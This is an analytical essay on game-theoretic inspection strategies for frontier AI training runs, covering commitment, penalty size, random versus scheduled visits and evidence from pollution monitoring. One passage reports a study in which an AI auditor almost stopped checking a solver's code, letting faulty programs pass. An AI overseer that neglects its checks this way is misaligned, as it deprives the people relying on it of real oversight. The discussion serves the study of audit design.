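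A commitment to inspect is hard to keep once everyone complies, because inspections then find nothing and an official who looks only at this year's budget could save $39 million by cancelling them. If developers expected the cancellation, all ten opportunistic runs would break the rule and cause $5 billion in harm. The inspector therefore has to keep paying for inspections even when it correctly expects them to find no violations.

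Gradual cuts have the same effect. If results stayed clean, the minimax regret schedule would go from 16 runs in the fourth year to 14 in the fifth and 12 in the sixth. Twelve is below the threshold, so opportunistic developers would begin to evade in the sixth year, when the inspector's record gave it the most reason yet to think the industry honest.

A statute can hold the inspector to the rate it promises. The Illinois Act only partly does this, because it requires a yearly audit but doesn't set a value of *q*. The European Commission's case-by-case evaluations are closer to the simultaneous game. An inspectorate without a statutory rate could publish the number of runs it examined each year. Developers would then notice if it broke its promise, though perhaps only after it had saved money for a year by inspecting less.

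### The penalty paradox

Tsebelis proved that if the police and the public choose simultaneously in his game, a higher penalty does not change how often people offend, but makes the police enforce the law less often. He explains that people first respond to the higher penalty by offending less. The police then patrol less because crime has fallen, and offending returns to its original level. Rewards for good behavior also leave offending unchanged, since they too change only the public's payoffs.

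The algebra is short. Suppose each inspection in the invented regime costs the same amount, *c* million dollars, however many there are. The inspector's loss per run is then

*cq* + 500*r*(1 − 0.8*q*),

and one more inspection is worth its price only if 400*r* exceeds *c*. If 400*r* is above *c*, the inspector wants to inspect everything, and if it is below, nothing. Evasion can therefore settle only at *r* = *c*/400, an expression that doesn't contain the penalty. The penalty appears in the deterrence threshold, which sets the inspection rate. At $6.25 million per inspection, evasion is 1.56 percent whether the penalty is $150 million or $600 million.

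A higher penalty doesn't reduce the inspector's total loss. At *r* = *c*/400, the terms containing *q* cancel and the loss is 500*r*, or $7.8 million per run, at every inspection rate. The inspector can spend less on inspections, but the extra undetected harm offsets the whole saving.

In the running example, the cost of each inspection instead rises with the inspection rate, and the paradox disappears. When a higher penalty lowers the inspection rate, each inspection becomes cheaper, so inspecting is still worthwhile even if evasion is rarer. Evasion therefore has to fall to *q*\*/20 before the inspector has no reason to inspect more often than the lower rate.

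| Penalty | Threshold | Evasion, constant cost | Evasion, rising cost | Loss per run, rising cost | The same, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75 million | 50% | 1.56% | 2.50% | $10.0 million | $2.5 million |
| $150 million | 31.3% | 1.56% | 1.56% | $6.8 million | $1.0 million |
| $300 million | 17.9% | 1.56% | 0.89% | $4.1 million | $0.3 million |
| $600 million | 9.6% | 1.56% | 0.48% | $2.3 million | $0.1 million |

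The last column agrees with the main reply to Tsebelis. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the paradox doesn't hold when the policymaker moves first. A committed inspector doesn't inspect less once developers respond, so a higher penalty makes deterrence cheaper. They also showed that in the simultaneous game the paradox holds only if the policies are discrete, such as "enforce" or "don't enforce", and the changes in payoffs are small. An inspector who can choose any rate, at rising cost, violates the first condition. A large enough cut in the penalty would violate the second. If the penalty in the invented regime is below $12.5 million, the threshold exceeds 100 percent and every opportunistic developer evades, however many runs the inspectors examine. The highest Illinois fine is well under that figure.

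The paradox also depends on who receives the fine. Kolokoltsov and colleagues assume that the inspector keeps it and that the offender's gain is the inspector's loss. In their equilibrium, the frequency of violations is *c*/(*d*(*G* + *F*)), which falls as the fine rises. If we adapt this formula to the invented regime, which has a separate figure for harm and a constant cost of $6.25 million, evasion would be 1.2 percent at a penalty of $150 million and just under 1 percent at $300 million. The larger fine gives the inspector a reason to keep looking after violations become rare. But keeping the fines also gives the inspector a reason to prefer some violations to none, which may be why a legislature would hesitate to fund an inspectorate that way.

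Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), in *Crime and Punishment*, debated whether such a simple game can describe enforcement at all. Bianco wanted a repeated game instead of a single encounter, and Ordeshook objected to representing a whole society with two players. Ordeshook's objection carries less weight for frontier AI, where one inspectorate faces about a dozen companies. But the same parties would meet every year, which strengthens Bianco's case for a repeated game. An inspector who expects to return would risk their reputation by cancelling visits, and that risk could partly substitute for a formal commitment.

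### A game between two AI systems

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the enforcement game to training AI systems in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. One system, the solver, answers questions. Another, the auditor, decides whether to send an answer for a costly check. Numerical rewards during training replace fines and budgets. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behavior more likely, and they don't suppose that a model reasons about its rewards.

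They assume that ordinary training gives the solver some extra benefit, Ω, from a bad answer that sounds persuasive. In the simplest version checks are accurate, and the equilibrium is

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

audit rate = Ω / (reward for a good answer − reward for a bad answer that is caught).

If the auditor gains 1 from each catch, loses 0.1 on each audit and loses a further 0.2 on each false alarm, the solver gives good answers 75 percent of the time. Punishing bad answers more severely lowers the audit rate but doesn't change the 75 percent, as Tsebelis found. Doubling the reward for a catch raises the share of good answers to 86 percent. This suggests paying human auditors for what they find. The Illinois Act forbids that, with good reason, because auditors paid this way would also profit from accusing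 compliant companies.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea with two copies of a small coding model. One, the solver, wrote programs, and the other, the auditor, tried to write a test that each faulty program would fail. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor almost stopped testing once correct programs became common. When measured midway through training, it declined to test 99.7 percent of the time, and errors passed unnoticed. The researchers then let a controller switch among eight sets of rewards based on results. With the controller, the share of attempts in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62 to 29 percent, while it stayed near 60 percent under the fixed rewards. Part of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer, mostly on problems it would have got wrong.

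The auditor's collapse clearly illustrates how an overseer can lose its incentive to inspect, but the evidence comes from one training run per method, on tasks where a computer can check every answer. On the theoretical side, Agarwal and colleagues find that learners who adjust gradually don't in general settle at the equilibrium, which is less reassuring than Tsebelis's account of adaptation. If regulators and companies also adjust gradually, evasion could swing well above and below its equilibrium rate for years.

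They propose a remedy that resembles commitment. A judge would review every answer that the auditor flags, plus a fixed random share of those it passes, and the auditor would lose reward for each error it let through. A regulator could copy this by having a second team re-examine a random sample of runs that passed inspection. Random review works only if the penalty is large enough, relative to the gain, to make a bad answer unprofitable.

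### Audits of data deletion

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that a company can break by degrees, unlike the rule in the invented regime, which a developer either breaks or doesn't. Privacy law in the European Union and China lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, but a model trained on the data retains traces of it. Machine unlearning removes or limits those traces without retraining the model from scratch, but the model loses some accuracy. The company chooses a level ε, where zero means complete removal and higher values mean more of the data's influence remains.

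The auditor chooses a number of tests, *m*, and fines the company if any test fails. In the simplified model, the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−*m*ε), where ε is the shortfall in deletion, so thorough deletion is hard to tell from full compliance and careless deletion is easy to catch. If a fine is worth 20 times the cost of a test, the auditor's best response to ε = 0.5 is about 4.6 tests on average, which detect the shortfall 90 percent of the time. At ε = 1, three tests detect it 95 percent of the time. When deletion requests increase, companies delete less thoroughly because compliance reduces accuracy more. Surprisingly, if fines and the volume of requests are both high, the auditor can then run fewer tests, because careless deletion is easier to catch. Lin and colleagues note that China's 2025 rules call for less frequent audits, but one country's rules could have many other explanations.

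They then compare undisclosed audits, where both sides choose simultaneously, with disclosed ones, where the auditor announces *m* first. Disclosure always raises the auditor's payoff, but it can weaken compliance, unlike commitment in the invented regime. The difference arises because the auditor in Lin and colleagues' model values fine revenue as well as compliance. If revenue matters enough, the auditor announces fewer tests, which lowers its costs and lets it collect more in fines because companies delete less. A legislature that wants compliance therefore has to fix the rate itself or keep fine revenue out of the inspectorate's budget.

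Higher fines also have diminishing returns in this model. In the simulations, compliance improves quickly until the fine is about twice the cost of a test, then levels off, because each further step towards complete deletion reduces accuracy more than the last. The simulations use a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, far smaller than any frontier model. They also assume that test errors are independent and that the auditor knows how much accuracy the company loses by deleting data. Companies would have good reason to overstate that loss.

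### The European maximum fine

The deterrence threshold is how often the Commission would have to inspect the runs of a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion to deter evasion. It assumes that the Commission always imposes the AI Act's maximum fine, here €300 million, and that a company caught evading also loses what it gained.

| Gain from an undetected violation | Threshold at *d* = 0.8 | Threshold at *d* = 0.4 |
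|---|---|---|
| €10 million | 4% | 8% |
| €50 million | 18% | 36% |
| €100 million | 31% | 63% |
| €300 million | 63% | No rate deters |
| €1 billion | 96% | No rate deters |

The gain and the penalty affect the required inspection rate only through their ratio, so a gain of €100 million requires the same 31 percent rate as the invented regime. At *d* = 0.8, inspecting every run deters gains of up to four times the fine, or €1.2 billion. At *d* = 0.4, it deters gains of only up to €200 million. When a violation is worth several hundred million euros, inspectors who miss less would help the Commission more than additional visits.

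It is also optimistic to assume that a company expects to pay the maximum fine. Lin and colleagues cite a count of investigations by European data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 1.3 percent ended in a fine, and courts or regulators later reduced many of the fines. The AI Act is a different law with a different enforcer, but a company may well expect similar leniency. If it expected to pay a tenth of the maximum, the threshold for a gain of €50 million at *d* = 0.8 would rise from 18 to 78 percent.

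The company also has to guess the inspection rate. With €100 million at stake, a company that expects inspectors to examine one run in five would break the rule, even if the Commission privately intended to examine half.

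## Dividing inspections when evaders choose where to violate

A developer that intends to break the rule can usually choose which of its runs to break it in, and some runs are harder to inspect than others. Suppose 20 of the 40 declared runs in the invented regime are well documented, so an inspection of a run that contains a violation finds it 80 percent of the time. The other 20 are poorly documented, and an inspection finds a violation in them only 40 percent of the time when there is one. The budget pays for 12 inspections.

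### Why the average misleads

| Inspections of well / poorly documented runs | Chance of detection, well documented | Chance of detection, poorly documented | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 0 | 48% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| 6 / 6 | 24% | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 4 / 8 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 0 / 12 | 0% | 24% | 12% | 0% |

When a developer can anticipate how inspections are divided and choose where to violate, the inspector should judge each division by its lowest chance of detection for any run. Examining only well-documented runs gives the highest average chance, 24 percent, and would be best if violations were spread evenly over the 40 runs, as the sampling formulas assumed. But a developer that expected this division would violate in a poorly documented run and face no risk. Drawing 12 runs uniformly from the list gives an average of 18 percent, while a developer that picks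 the least risky run faces 12 percent. Examining four well-documented runs and eight poorly documented ones makes the lowest chance as high as possible.

Using the average detection probability also gives the wrong number of inspections. At the invented regime's gain and penalty, developers comply only if they expect at least a 25 percent chance of detection. An inspector who used the average of 0.6 would calculate that 17 inspections were enough. But spreading 17 inspections uniformly leaves only a 17 percent chance of detection at the poorly documented runs, where a violation still earns $16 million on average. Uniform sampling needs 25 inspections to deter violations there and costs $156 million. Equalising the chance of detection across the two groups takes 19 inspections and costs $90 million.

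### The weakest part of a regime

Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole verification regime. They split its work into four tasks:

- confirming that developers describe their declared computing accurately
- confirming that the declared work follows the rules
- checking for undeclared work in known data centres
- checking for hidden data centres

An evader has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the one least likely to catch it. The regime's chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly the chance that its weakest check will detect it.

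If the four chances of detection were 90, 80, 60 and 20 percent, the regime would catch a well-informed evader about 20 percent of the time. Raising the highest chance from 90 to 99 percent would not change that. Adding an independent source of evidence that catches half of what the weakest check misses would raise the lowest chance from 20 to 60 percent. This is one reason Baker and colleagues want several layers of verification, each covering all four tasks.

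Baker and colleagues add two qualifications. An evader may accept a higher risk of detection if the safer route is expensive, as building a secret data centre would be. It may also split a violation into smaller ones under different tasks, which could make detection more or less likely. If two parts each carry an independent 20 percent risk of detection, the combined risk is 36 percent, but if each carries only 5 percent, the combined risk is just under 10 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each task at half the overall limit.

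The weakest part may also be in another inspector's territory. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023) models several defenders who each protect some targets and would rather see certain targets attacked than others. The attacker goes wherever total coverage is lowest, so more coverage in one place only moves the attack. If Illinois and the European Union set their inspection rates separately, a stricter programme in one could similarly push violations into the other, and each would have some reason to let that happen.

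### The equalising rule

For groups of *N*ᵢ runs with detection probabilities *d*ᵢ, the inspector should set the inspection rates *q*ᵢ so that *d*ᵢ*q*ᵢ is the same everywhere. With *n* inspections in total, this gives

*q*ᵢ = *P* / *d*ᵢ, where *P* = *n* / Σ(*N*ᵢ / *d*ᵢ).

*P* is then the chance of detecting any given violation. In the example, the sum is 20/0.8 + 20/0.4 = 75, so *P* is 12/75, or 16 percent. The inspection rates are 20 percent for well-documented runs and 40 percent for poorly documented ones. No other division of 12 inspections guarantees a higher chance of detection, because moving an inspection from one group to the other lowers the chance in the group that loses it.

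Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, derive this rule for police searching warehouses and credit an earlier version to a model of predators and prey. The evader also follows an equalising rule, using each poorly documented run twice as often as each well-documented one, so an inspection is equally likely to find a violation in either group. An inspector who saw equal success rates might conclude that violations are equally common in both groups, when they are twice as common in the poorly documented group, where they are harder to find.

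When every run has the same detection probability and offers the same gain, the formula gives every run the same inspection rate, so uniform random selection is the best strategy even though evaders don't choose their runs at random. If the inspector always examined the same 12 runs, a developer could safely commit violations in the other 28. Drawing 12 runs at random instead, with *d* = 0.8, gives a violation in any run a 24 percent chance of being detected, and the developer cannot improve its odds by choosing a particular run.

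If the gain from a violation differs between runs, the inspector has to equalise the evader's expected profit instead of the chance of detection. Suppose a violation in a well-documented run were worth $100 million instead of $50 million. Deterring it would take a 40 percent chance of detection, so the inspector would need to examine ten of those runs and 12 or 13 of the others.

A calculated rate rarely gives a whole number of inspections. For example, the 19 inspections that deter violations in both groups divide into about 6.3 and 12.7. The inspector can examine six well-documented and 13 poorly documented runs with probability two-thirds, and seven and 12 otherwise. Bahamondes and Dahan give a fast method for randomizing this way when there are many sites.

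#### When the rule reaches its limit

With 30 inspections, the inspector examines all 20 poorly documented runs and half of the others, and every violation has a 40 percent chance of being detected. Ten more inspections would cost another $175 million and raise that chance only for well-documented runs, since all the poorly documented ones are already inspected. A developer planning one violation would choose a poorly documented run, where the chance of detection would still be 40 percent. Requiring better records would therefore help more than adding inspections.

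The number of violations also matters, because a site may have room for only a few. Suppose a developer has eight violations to place at two data centres, one with room for a single violation and the other with room for all eight. Inspectors can visit one site and have a 50 percent chance of finding whatever is there. In Bahamondes and Dahan's model, they should always visit the large site, even though the developer will then place a violation at the small one. At least seven of the eight violations must be at the large site, so a visit there finds 3.5 on average, compared with 0.5 at the small one.

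#### Whether to publish the rates

In this model, whatever the evader gains the inspector loses, so neither side benefits from learning the other's probabilities in advance. The inspector can therefore publish the 20 and 40 percent rates as long as the draw stays secret. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that, in a broader class of games, the best strategy to announce is also an equilibrium strategy when nothing is announced, provided the defender could always leave out part of a planned patrol. This result often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as a developer with several violating runs could. Commitment still matters for the total number of inspections.

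#### A few thorough inspections or many brief ones

The rule treats every inspection as equally thorough, but an inspector could also examine more runs less carefully. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour on this choice for one inspector and two inspected parties. Suppose a full inspection finds a violation 80 percent of the time. Picking one party at random and inspecting it fully then gives each party a 40 percent chance of detection. The inspector should do this if half an inspection finds a violation only 30 percent of the time, but should divide the effort equally if half an inspection finds it 60 percent of the time. Auditors who have to understand a whole training run before they can recognise a violation are probably closer to the first case, and those who check chip counts may be closer to the second.

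### Runs missing from the list

Inspectors cannot catch an undeclared run by inspecting declared runs more often, so an inspectorate that expects determined evaders has to spend part of its budget on finding undeclared runs.

The equalising rule suggests how much to spend on inspecting declared runs and how much on searching for undeclared ones. Suppose a search programme has a 10 percent chance of finding an undeclared run, and developers can move a violation to an undeclared run at no cost. A developer never has to accept more than a 10 percent risk of being caught. Twelve inspections of declared runs give a 16 percent chance of detecting a violation there and cost $36 million. Eight inspections, allocated by the rule, give almost 11 percent and cost $16 million, which leaves $20 million to improve the search.

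Hiding a run costs money, though, so a lower chance of detection may deter it. If hiding the run costs the developer $30 million, its average profit is 50 − 30 − 200*s* million dollars, where *s* is the chance that the search succeeds. The profit falls to zero at *s* = 10 percent, compared with 25 percent for a declared run. Measures that make hiding more expensive can therefore replace some searching.

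Chip records are one source of information about undeclared runs. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to relying on detecting secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers may learn to train one model across many sites. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. If governments tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

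Records of existing chips are much less complete. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace owners, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is too loose to rule out a secret frontier run, because a cluster of 25,000 chips, one-fortieth of that number, could reach the Illinois threshold in 116 days.

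Power records and satellite images can help inspectors find buildings that might be data centres. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity at a steady rate and needs unusual cooling equipment. Some industrial sites have similar power use, so a match is a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation.

People are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and they can help with all four verification tasks. How well these programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Interviews have a similar weakness, since staff may be able to lie undetected. Intelligence agencies may be able to act without the other side's cooperation, but third parties find it harder to check their claims.

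*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden computing capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous models come to require less computing power, but advises against concentrating research there because progress may be easier elsewhere. Weakest-link reasoning supports spending on the weakest part only if the money improves it. A government that cannot make its searches much better might achieve more by tracking new chips, which limits how many can go missing.

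### Detection rates measured on cooperative companies

An inspector needs values of *d* to use the equalising rule. Tests with planted violations at cooperating companies can supply them, but may overstate *d* for a company that has prepared to hide a real violation from the inspector.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study this problem in fairness audits. The auditor sends a model a set of cases and compares how often each of two groups of people gets a favourable decision. A dishonest company can give the auditor different answers from those its users get, so the auditor also checks the answers against a benchmark of what an honest model would plausibly say. They prove that if at least one plausible model is fair, a company that knows the benchmark can always pass both checks, so the probability of detecting this kind of dishonesty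 is zero.

They then tested audits with a private benchmark on census data and photographs of celebrities. Companies could still conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups. Increasing the number of cases from 100 to 5,000 eliminated the concealable difference in only one of four settings, where the task was easy and honest models gave similar answers. In the other three, honest models varied enough to leave the auditor unsure what an honest answer looked like, so companies could still conceal some of the difference.

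The study deliberately makes the auditor's task hard by assuming that the company can recognise all the test cases and see them together before it answers. Its models are also small, and fairness audits differ from inspections of training runs, so the figures don't give a value of *d* for frontier developers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) had left open whether practical audits could withstand manipulation at all.

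Whether a company knows which reports an auditor will check can matter more than how often the auditor checks. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports to an auditor 12 times. When the company knew which reports the auditor would check and adapted its behavior, none of five audit policies ever caught it. When the auditor chose reports at random and kept the choice private, it caught the company in all 30 simulations. Another kind of misreporting escaped all three fixed schedules, but the auditor caught it at the first check after requiring a minimum amount of evidence. The simulations use invented data and give the company no gains or penalties, so they cannot show how often real companies behave this way.

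An inspectorate could get a more realistic *d* by asking a separate team to plant violations, paying that team for each one the inspectors miss, and keeping the tests private. Even then, a company with $50 million at stake might try harder to hide a violation than the team did.

Overestimating the detection probabilities leads the inspector to divide inspections wrongly only if the ratio between the probabilities is also wrong, because the equalising rule uses only that ratio. If the true values in the example were 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, the inspector should still examine four well-documented runs and eight poorly documented ones, although the guaranteed chance of detection would fall from 16 to 8 percent. If the true values were 0.8 and 0.2, that division would also guarantee 8 percent, but the best division, about two and ten, would raise the guarantee to 9.6 percent.

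An inspector who isn't sure the groups differ could sample uniformly. But if *d* is 0.8 for well-documented runs, the four-and-eight division guarantees more than uniform sampling whenever *d* is below about 0.53 for the others. If *d* were 0.8 for both groups, the uneven division would guarantee 16 percent, compared with 24 percent for uniform sampling.

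## Timing inspections during and between training runs

A developer that can choose where to break the rule can usually choose when. If it knows inspectors come every March, it can train a forbidden model between April and June. The calculations so far did not include timing because the inspector drew runs from a list, so the date made no difference. An inspectorate that visits sites has to decide how often to visit and how much the developer may know about the dates.

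### Visits and the length of a run

If visits come at random moments, *v* times a year on average, and one visit makes the next neither more nor less likely, a run of *T* years meets at least one visit with probability

1 − e^(−*vT*).

The chance that at least one visit falls within a three-month run is 22 percent at one visit a year, 63 percent at four and 95 percent at twelve. If each visit has an independent 80 percent chance of finding the violation, the exponent becomes −*dvT* and the chances of detection fall to 18, 55 and 91 percent.

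Developers in the invented regime comply if they expect at least a 25 percent chance of detection. Achieving that chance takes about 1.4 visits a year to each site for three-month runs and about 4.3 for one-month runs. The necessary frequency is inversely proportional to the length of the run, which developers can shorten by using more chips. The cluster of 25,000 chips in the first section needs 116 days to reach the Illinois threshold, but 100,000 of the same chips need 29 days. With four random visits a year, the chance that at least one falls during the run drops from 72 to 27 percent. A schedule that suits today's clusters will therefore become too infrequent as clusters grow, even if the rule stays the same.

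### Fixed dates and random dates

The table gives the chance that a 90-day run meets at least one visit.

| Arrangement | Developer ignores the dates | Developer plans around them | What the developer can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four evenly spaced dates a year | 99% | 0% | Every visit |
| Five evenly spaced dates a year | 100% | 100% | Every visit |
| One random date in each quarter | 83% | 10% after a visit on the tenth day | That the rest of the quarter is free |
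| Four random dates a year on average | 63% | 63% | Only the average |
| Permanent presence | 100% | 100% | That inspectors are always there |

Evenly spaced visits cover more of the year than random ones because they never fall close together. But four visits a year leave gaps of 91 days, and a developer who knows the dates can fit a 90-day run into any gap. A fifth visit shortens the gaps to 73 days, too short for the run. Five published dates are better than five random ones against a violation that takes months and cannot be paused, because random visits would miss the 90-day run 29 percent of the time. Published dates work badly against a violation that a developer can finish between visits or suspend for a day, such as neglecting a safeguard.

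One random visit per quarter works well against a developer that pays no attention to the visits, but an attentive developer can infer from each visit that no other will come until the next quarter. If the inspectors come on the tenth day of the quarter, a developer that starts its run that evening is safe for the next 81 days, and the run has only a 10 percent chance of still being under way at the next visit.

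### A developer that counts visits

The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed this problem for arms control at the RAND Corporation in 1962. In his model, the inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the inspected party sees each inspection, so it knows how many remain. The inspected party can violate at most once. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period but cannot reveal an earlier one. The inspector scores +1 for a caught violation, −1 for an uncaught one and 0 for compliance, and the inspected party's scores are the opposite.

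With two periods and one inspection, the inspector's scores are:

| | Developer complies now | Developer violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | +1 |
| Wait | 0 | −1 |

Inspecting a compliant developer scores −1 because it uses up the only inspection, and the developer then violates in the second period without being caught. Waiting while the developer complies scores 0, because the inspector can still inspect the last period and the developer knows it.

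If the inspector inspects now with probability *p*, its expected score is −*p* when the developer complies and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 when the developer violates. The developer would choose whichever action gives the inspector the lower score, so the inspector does best by making the two scores equal. That gives *p* = 1/3 and an expected score of −1/3.

With three periods, only the lower left entry changes. If the inspector waits and the developer complies, they are back in the two-period game, which is worth −1/3. The equation becomes

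−*p* − (1 − *p*)/3 = 2*p* − 1,

so *p* = 1/4 and the expected score is −1/2. With *n* periods and one inspection, the probability is 1/(*n* + 1) and the score is −(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which approaches −1 as the single inspection has to cover more time.

In the three-period game, the inspector visits with probability 1/4 in each of the first two periods and 1/2 in the last. A developer that waits until the last period takes no risk, because by then it knows whether the inspector has used the inspection, and it violates only if so. To make waiting less attractive, the inspector has to save the inspection for the last period more often than it would if all three periods were equally likely.

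### Many violations and a fixed quota

Von Stengel extended the game to several inspections and several violations, each with its own reward. In his example, a state steals nuclear material in stages, and the last theft is worth most because it completes a bomb. A caught violator pays *b* times the reward it was after, and the game ends. With *n* periods and *m* inspections left, the inspector should inspect now with probability

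*p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*),

where *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *b*^(*m* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *m*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. If *b* is zero, the formula reduces to *m*/*n*, and every set of dates is equally likely.

The formula does not include the number of violations or the rewards, so the inspector can follow the schedule without knowing what happened in the periods it did not inspect. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward. Illinois caps its fines at fixed amounts regardless of what the developer stood to gain, so an inspector there could not rely on this result.

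In the invented regime the penalty is three times the gain, so *b* is 3. Suppose inspectors visit a site four times in twelve months, a violation lasts one month, and a visit during that month always reveals it. The formula gives a 21 percent chance of a visit in the first month, well below the 33 percent of an even spread, because the inspector again holds visits back. Even so, a developer that counts visits earns $7.7 million a year on average. If it could not see the visits and the inspector chose the four months evenly at random, a violation in any month would have a one in three chance of detection and would lose the developer $16.7 million on average.

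The inspector can solve this by dropping the quota, but not by keeping visits secret, because a developer will always notice a visit. If the inspector decides each month by a separate draw with a probability just above 25 percent, the developer can't use past visits to predict future ones, and a violation is unprofitable in every month. This takes about three visits a year on average, fewer than the four that failed. Von Stengel suggests a similar extension of his model, in which a treaty would set an overall frequency and a public randomising device instead of a number of inspections. The drawback is an uneven budget. About 5 percent of years would bring six or more visits to the site, and about 3 percent would bring none, though the variation would mostly average out for an inspectorate with many sites.

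The quota also limits what commitment can achieve, because the developer complies only while inspections remain. In the twelve-month example, the inspections run out early in 15 percent of years, and the developer then violates. Commitment still helps the inspector. Suppose that in the two-period game a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as an uncaught one, instead of scoring +1, because it means the regime failed to deter. Commitment then halves the inspector's expected loss, from 2/3 to 1/3 of the loss from an uncaught violation.

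### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Real organisations may not bother to calculate as perfectly as Dresher's developer does. The clearest measured evidence that they respond to a published schedule comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied monitors used to enforce the federal limits on fine particles. Many of these monitors sample only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates before the year begins.

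Nobody on the ground measures pollution on the other five days, so Zou used a satellite that passes over at about 10:30 every morning and records how much sunlight the particles block. The data cover 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual one between weekdays and weekends. Almost nothing else in the economy follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause.

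Several checks support this reading. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring, nor at more than 800 sites that mostly follow the same calendar but measure pollutants without a legal limit. When 490 of the sites that monitored one day in six closed, the gap around them disappeared. Pollution there rose on the days when the monitors would have run and hardly changed on the others, so polluters had been reducing emissions on monitored days rather than shifting them to other days.

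The gap was above average, at over 7 percent, in places where the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual standard, and there was no gap where the air was far cleaner than the standard. Local governments, which face the penalties when a county fails to meet the standard, seem to have contributed to the gap. On monitored days, they were 10 percent more likely to begin a public warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy.

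An AI inspectorate should expect the same concentration, since only the few developers close to the limit would study a published calendar. The 1.6 percent figure doesn't apply to AI developers, because it measures an amount of pollution, not a share of violators. A city can also cut pollution for a day more easily than a company can hide a training run, so the comparison fits rules about safeguards better than rules about the size of runs. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days under a single published calendar, so the study does not show how much better a random schedule would have done.

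More frequent monitoring seemed to help. At sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was below 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zou suggests that doubling the frequency may be a practical remedy, but warns that polluters can still exploit the denser schedule, since a gap appeared at those sites far from any daily monitor.

### When periodic reviews are better

Random dates also have a drawback, because an inspector learns very little from a visit a week after the last one. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, weigh this drawback against the benefit for incentives. In their model, a company's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but it is more likely to be high if the company makes an effort. The regulator can pay to inspect and publish the result. Between inspections the public can only guess the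 company's quality, and the company's income depends on that guess.

If the regulator cares mainly about the company's effort, the best schedule is random, with the same chance of a visit every day. If it cares mainly about information, the best schedule is periodic. If it cares about both, it should wait a set time after each visit, then inspect with some probability as soon as that time is up. Otherwise, it should inspect at random at a constant rate from then until the next visit.

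Random visits can keep a company working with fewer inspections than fixed visits. Suppose that quality lasts about a year, that the company discounts future income by 10 percent a year, and that effort costs half as much as a perfect reputation earns. Under the formulas of Varas and colleagues, random visits keep the company working at an average of 1.34 a year, while fixed visits can be at most six and a half months apart, or 1.84 a year. With fixed dates, the company's incentive is weakest just after a visit, when the next is furthest away. The regulator has to choose an interval short enough to keep the company working at that point, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary the rest of the time. With random visits at a constant rate, the incentive is the same every day.

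Varas and colleagues illustrate the two cases with real inspections. Restaurant inspectors in the United States come at random, since a kitchen can clean up for a known date. Aircraft get periodic checks, because finding a hazard matters more than motivating the airline. The researchers also show that a periodic schedule is better when information is valuable and inspections are cheap enough. METR's plan to repeat its risk reports periodically fits this pattern, because its main purpose is to find out what models can do. A check on whether a developer secretly exceeded a ceiling is more like a restaurant inspection, so random timing suits it better.

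Two of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. The first is that companies behave well only to protect their reputation, since the model leaves out fines. Varas and colleagues expect that adding direct penalties would make periodic reviews more attractive, because the company would need less persuading. The second is that the regulator keeps to its schedule. A regulator that inspects hundreds of restaurants can show that it visited a tenth of them each month, but with about a dozen AI developers, outsiders could hardly tell a random schedule from one chosen for convenience.

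Self-reporting may also favor fixed dates. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that periodic inspections achieve the greatest compliance when the inspected party can disclose its own lapses. The inspector suspends these inspections while the party admits to a lapse. The Illinois Act already requires developers to report serious incidents, so a regulator there could try this, but it would depend on developers noticing their lapses and expecting better treatment for reporting them.

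### Which clock to use for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its inspection intervals on an estimate of how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into weapon parts. From this, it sets a timeliness goal, the time within which inspectors should detect that material is missing.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | About one to three weeks | One month |
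| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Three to twelve months | One year |

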